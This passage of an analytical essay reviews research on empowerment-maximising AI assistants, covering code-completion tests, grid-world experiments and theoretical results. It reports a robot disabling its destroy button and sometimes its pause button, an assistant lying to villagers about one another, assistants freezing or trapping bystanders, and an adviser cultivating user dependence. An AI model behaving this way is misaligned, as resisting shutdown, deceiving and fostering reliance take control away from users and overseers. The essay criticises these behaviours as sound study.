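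London and Heidari set a stricter test for overruling a competent adult. They imagine two friends talking on an underground platform. One of them wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto a downtown train, and the other pulls him off. They consider this justified because four conditions hold:

1. The friend knows what he would choose if he were thinking clearly.
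2. He is unaware of a fact that would change his mind.
3. There is no time to tell him.
4. Pulling him off does him less harm than the mistake would.

An assistant on a phone will rarely meet the third condition, because it can nearly always tell its user what it knows. If it suspects that the buyer of her land is a swindler, it should say so and let her decide. London and Heidari are more comfortable with restrictions that people arrange for themselves. An older man who worries about fraud could set up a system that stops him from buying gift cards just after a suspicious call. Similarly, the woman could tell her assistant, when nobody is pressing her to sell, to delay any sale of land for a week.

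## What option-expanding AI systems have done in tests, and how they go wrong

Researchers have built and tested assistants that do simple tasks, such as moving boxes around a small grid or finishing lines of computer code. These tasks are simpler than that of the imaginary phone assistant, which keeps or sells a farmer's bus pass.

### From simulated grids to programmers

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) traces this work to Yuqing Du and colleagues, who in 2020 built an assistant that estimated a person's empowerment by simulating random actions. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues replaced the simulations with a measure that a neural network could learn. Both teams worked mainly in grid worlds and simple video games.

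The 2024 measure, *effective empowerment*, is the influence a person has when she acts as she usually does. It is much easier to compute than channel capacity, but options she rarely takes add little to it. If a woman can reliably choose between farming and studying, her channel capacity is 1 bit. If she farms with probability 0.98, her effective empowerment is 0.14 bits, and if she is certain to farm, it is zero. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would therefore lose almost nothing on that measure by selling the bus pass she would need to study.

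Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start well and then run on, making decisions that the programmer wanted to make. Ellis and colleagues wanted theirs to write only the predictable parts and stop at the next real decision. They took finished programs, cut each one at a random point, and used a language model to find the longest continuation that it considered likely. In symbols, they chose the largest length *i* for which

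−log *π̂*(next *i* tokens | program so far) < *η*,

where tokens are words or pieces of words, *π̂* is the model's probability and *η* is a limit on how surprising the continuation may be. They then trained the assistant to write that much and no more. The training needed no feedback from people, and the model that judged likelihood never saw the problem that the program was meant to solve.

In the first test, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. The table gives the share solved with the new method and with the best alternative. The alternatives included untrained assistants and assistants trained on fixed-length continuations.

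| Assistant | Gemma as programmer: new method | Gemma: best alternative | Llama as programmer: new method | Llama: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The new method came first in all six pairings, though its two-point lead with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer is within the margin of error. The abstract gives an average improvement of 192 per cent, but that figure fits only one pairing, and only when the method is compared with an alternative that wasn't the strongest.

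Eighteen people then tried the method. Each worked on a programming problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The other assistant was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the eighteen said they would enjoy the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that result could easily be chance.

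The new assistant also made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and its suggestions were about half as long, so people may just have liked being interrupted less. The study measured what people accepted and enjoyed, which is weak evidence about what the assistant enabled them to do.

Stopping where the text becomes hard to predict makes sense for code, because few programmers want to make predictable choices such as how to close a bracket. It would work badly for the farmer, because in a district where every woman farms, her next seed order is very easy to predict. An assistant trained this way would fill in the order and leave her to choose only the delivery date.

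The one experiment in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper comes closer to the capability approach, because it counts goals whether or not the person is likely to pursue them. A simulated person stands behind a locked door in a small grid. The robot doesn't know where the person wants to go, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The formula can therefore produce helpful behaviour. But Heitzig and Potham didn't compare the robot with any other system, so the experiment doesn't show whether a robot that guessed the person's goal would have done as well.

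Researchers have since computed empowerment in more complex settings, but for the AI agent's own benefit. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, treat an agent's empowerment as the number of skills it could carry out from its current position. An agent that maximised this number built a house in the computer game Crafter. The same method might help an assistant estimate a person's options outside a tiny grid. But it matters whose options the formula counts, because Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would seek power.

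### What Heitzig and Potham's system would do in theory

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper contains no experiments. It works out how a system that followed their formula would behave in several simple situations.

The first concerns how many options to offer. Suppose a person wants one item on a menu of *k* items, and is e^*β* times as likely to pick it as to pick any particular other item. Her chance of getting what she wants is then

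e^*β* / (e^*β* + *k* − 1),

which falls as the menu grows. The system gains from adding goals but loses from making each less reliable, and its measure of her power is highest at

*k* = (e^*β* − 1) / (*ζ* − 1),

where *ζ* sets how strongly the formula favours reliable options. With *β* = 2 and *ζ* = 2, this is about six. A menu of two gives her 0.63 bits, a menu of six 1.09 bits and a menu of twenty 0.65 bits. A system that maximised channel capacity would make the menu as long as it could.

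So the formula avoids overwhelming people with choices, but its highest-scoring menu is still rather long. With six items, she gets what she wants only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent with two. That success rate may be acceptable when she is choosing lunch, but it would be alarming if she were choosing medicines. Raising *ζ* to 3 shortens the menu to about three items and increases her chance of getting what she wants to 79 per cent.

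The system would also ask for confirmation. Suppose the farmer wants her assistant either to keep her land or to sell it, and gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Each round of questions reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1 per cent, and if her answers conflict, the assistant starts again. Her capability for either goal is 0.891 if the assistant obeys her first answer, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once (two rounds in all), and 0.958 if it asks her to confirm twice. The system would therefore ask her to confirm once, although in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper it asks back twice. It has another reason to wait when an act is irreversible, but it would eventually obey, since an order that it never carried out would give her no power.

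The system would make binding promises about how it will respond to a person, because she can plan better if she knows what it will do. It would probably also withhold dangerous tools from someone it expected to harm herself with them. Heitzig and Potham haven't proved that it would do this, but if it did, it would be overruling an adult based on a forecast.

Its behaviour around off switches is more worrying. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because pressing that button would permanently deprive the person of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it predicts that she will press it often. Suppose she has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without. At a discount factor of 0.99, the robot leaves the pause button on only if the chance of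 her pressing it at any given opportunity is below about 1 in 11. If its help were worth 20 bits instead of 10, the limit would fall to roughly 1 in 20, so a more useful robot would disable the button at a lower chance of being paused.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether resisting being switched off is undesirable, since the robot resists only when doing so raises people's total power as measured by the formula. This is a poor defence, because people most need an off switch when the formula or the robot's model of the world is wrong.

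Heitzig and Potham also suspect, but have not proved, that the system might mislead people about one another. Suppose each villager would help to repair a road only if she expected the others to help. An assistant could tell each of them that her neighbours had already agreed. The villagers would repair the road and could then reach more of their goals, so the formula would reward the lie. The formula leaves out Sen's process aspect of freedom, as it did when it justified compulsory lessons for adults. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions. That would discourage this lie, but not lies about other things.

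### Options nobody values

The tests and the theory suggest that an option-expanding assistant can fail in four ways. It can add worthless options, help one person at another's expense, misjudge how people behave, or make them dependent on it.

The example in which an empowerment-maximising assistant prefers seven useless switches to four useful buttons is invented, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise by chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations in which a person could take any of eight actions leading to five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal, so the environments contained nothing like the useless switches. They ranked the situations by channel capacity and by *goal revelation*, which is how much an onlooker could learn about the person's goal from what happens. The two rankings had the same situation at the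 top only 58 per cent of the time.

Goal revelation and channel capacity usually gave similar rankings. The situation with the most goal revelation ranked, on average, above 98 per cent of the others in channel capacity. Using simple channel capacity may therefore do little harm where every outcome matters to somebody. It becomes dangerous when a system can create new things to control, as a phone assistant can by adding another page of settings.

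The main remedy is to count goals, as Heitzig and Potham's formula does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a check on systems already in use. It compares *p*, how often people get what they were trying to get, with *q*, how often they would get it by chance:

*d* = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

If people have four possible goals and succeed 90 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance, *d* is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. But if the buttons were mixed up so that people always got one of the things they didn't want, *p* would be 0 and *d* would still be 0.42 bits. An auditor therefore has to check both that *d* is high and that people succeed more often than chance, which requires knowing what each person was trying to do.

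### Gains at someone else's expense

An assistant that serves one person can reduce other people's options without aiming to. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids, each containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes that could block the way. They trained one version of the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to work out the user's goal and help her reach it. Neither version took the bystander into account. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

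| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal, or built a narrow gap and stood in it. When given the power to freeze the bystander for three turns, the goal-inferring assistant used it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

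The results favour empowerment over inferred goals when the assistant is powerful, which is encouraging for protecting options. But an assistant that harms bystanders in a quarter of cases is hardly safe. The percentages also depend on the grids, which Yang and colleagues generated so that the user started hemmed in by boxes, and on the comparison with an assistant acting at random. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. A comparison with an assistant that did nothing would have distinguished leaving someone stuck from trapping her.

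Yang and colleagues tried an objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. They used another 110 layouts. The assistant that served only the user had harmed the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached her own goals less often. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

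Heitzig and Potham's formula deals with the conflict by giving more weight to people with less power. In theory, it would divide money equally between two people unless power rose very steeply with money. It also requires a model of everyone affected, and the user would have to give up even more when her neighbours are poor. She would give up less under a rule that kept other people's options above a minimum.

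### Errors about how people behave

All of these systems rely on a model of what people do, and that model can be wrong. Yang and colleagues' empowerment-maximising assistant assumed that the bystander moved at random, when the bystander was actually taking the shortest route to a goal. Yang and colleagues think this error made the assistant gentler, because its model already allowed for interruptions and so gave it less reason to freeze anyone. Such errors can't be relied on to have the same effect elsewhere.

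Heitzig and Potham's menu example shows how an error can do harm. Suppose the system overestimates how reliably people choose, setting *β* at 3 when the true value is 2. It will offer 19 items instead of six, and people will get what they want only 29 per cent of the time, not the 53 per cent the system predicts.

The model can also build in a custom that a programme is trying to overcome. Heitzig and Potham allow for people sometimes following habit or social norms whatever their goals. Suppose the model predicts that a woman who wanted to study would still follow local custom and stay on the farm nine times in ten. Her capability for studying is then 0.1, which the formula squares when *ζ* is 2. If her capability for farming is 1, the bus pass adds log₂(1 + 0.01) = 0.014 bits to her power, instead of the full bit it would add if she could freely use it. The assistant would therefore give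 up the pass for almost any other gain. The low figure may be accurate, since custom does limit what she can do, but it should be a reason to help her resist the custom, not to stop protecting the pass.

Heitzig and Potham worry that training may produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, so that a system scores well by overestimating what people can do. They have no complete remedy, but the slack in how their system chooses its actions limits the damage from any one error, and they call for independent experts to attack the whole design. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' records of success would also help, because an auditor who saw people succeed 29 per cent of the time when the system predicted 53 per cent would know that something was wrong.

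### Dependence on the assistant

An assistant can expand what a person is able to do today while making her less able to manage without it. Heitzig and Potham's system has some reason to let this happen, because it counts what she can do with its help. They propose making the system assume a small chance, at every step, that it will break down or even start working against people. It would then have a reason to teach her how to fill in a form, as well as filling it in for her, because only the teaching would still help her if the system failed.

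An assistant rewarded for approval may have an incentive to encourage dependence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser whose influence grows as people follow its advice. If the adviser is rewarded for approval in each round, it can gain more by building up reliance first and exploiting it later. In the paper's worked example, this strategy never increases its reward in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, and capping its influence limits the loss, but neither undoes harm already done.

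In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations from everyday use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt values that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships or other personal matters. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 or 100 exchanges, and seemed to send them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

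Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average, so a system trained on approval could learn to produce more such conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier reply. Among conversations that users chose to rate, these risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only mean that different people were sending ratings.

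These figures don't measure whether people became less able to act for themselves. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured risks, because they could seldom see what users did after a conversation. They also deliberately left out most loss of skill. In their view, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver is no less empowered. That is reasonable as long as the receiver works. If it might fail, Wolff and de-Shalit's point about security applies, because she can find her way only while someone else keeps the satellites running.

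*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses language models to write questions from imaginary users and grade assistants' answers. It tests six behaviours that bear on people's control over their own lives, and it found that assistants at the time gave low to moderate support for such control. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values, so an average score could hide a serious fault. Measuring how the assistants' answers affect people would require a study of real users.

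The most direct way to measure dependence on an assistant is to take it away. In Ellis and colleagues' study, people worked alone only at the beginning. Researchers could instead give people a new problem to solve alone after several months with the assistant, and compare them with similar people who had never used it. The cash programme in Malawi looked much better before anyone checked what happened when the payments stopped, and an assistant could also look much better before anyone checks how people do without it.

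A lower score wouldn't always mean the assistant had narrowed people's options. A programmer who has forgotten some commands but can look them up in a minute has lost very little, but a farmer who can no longer fill in her own forms has lost much more if the phone company can cut off her service next month.
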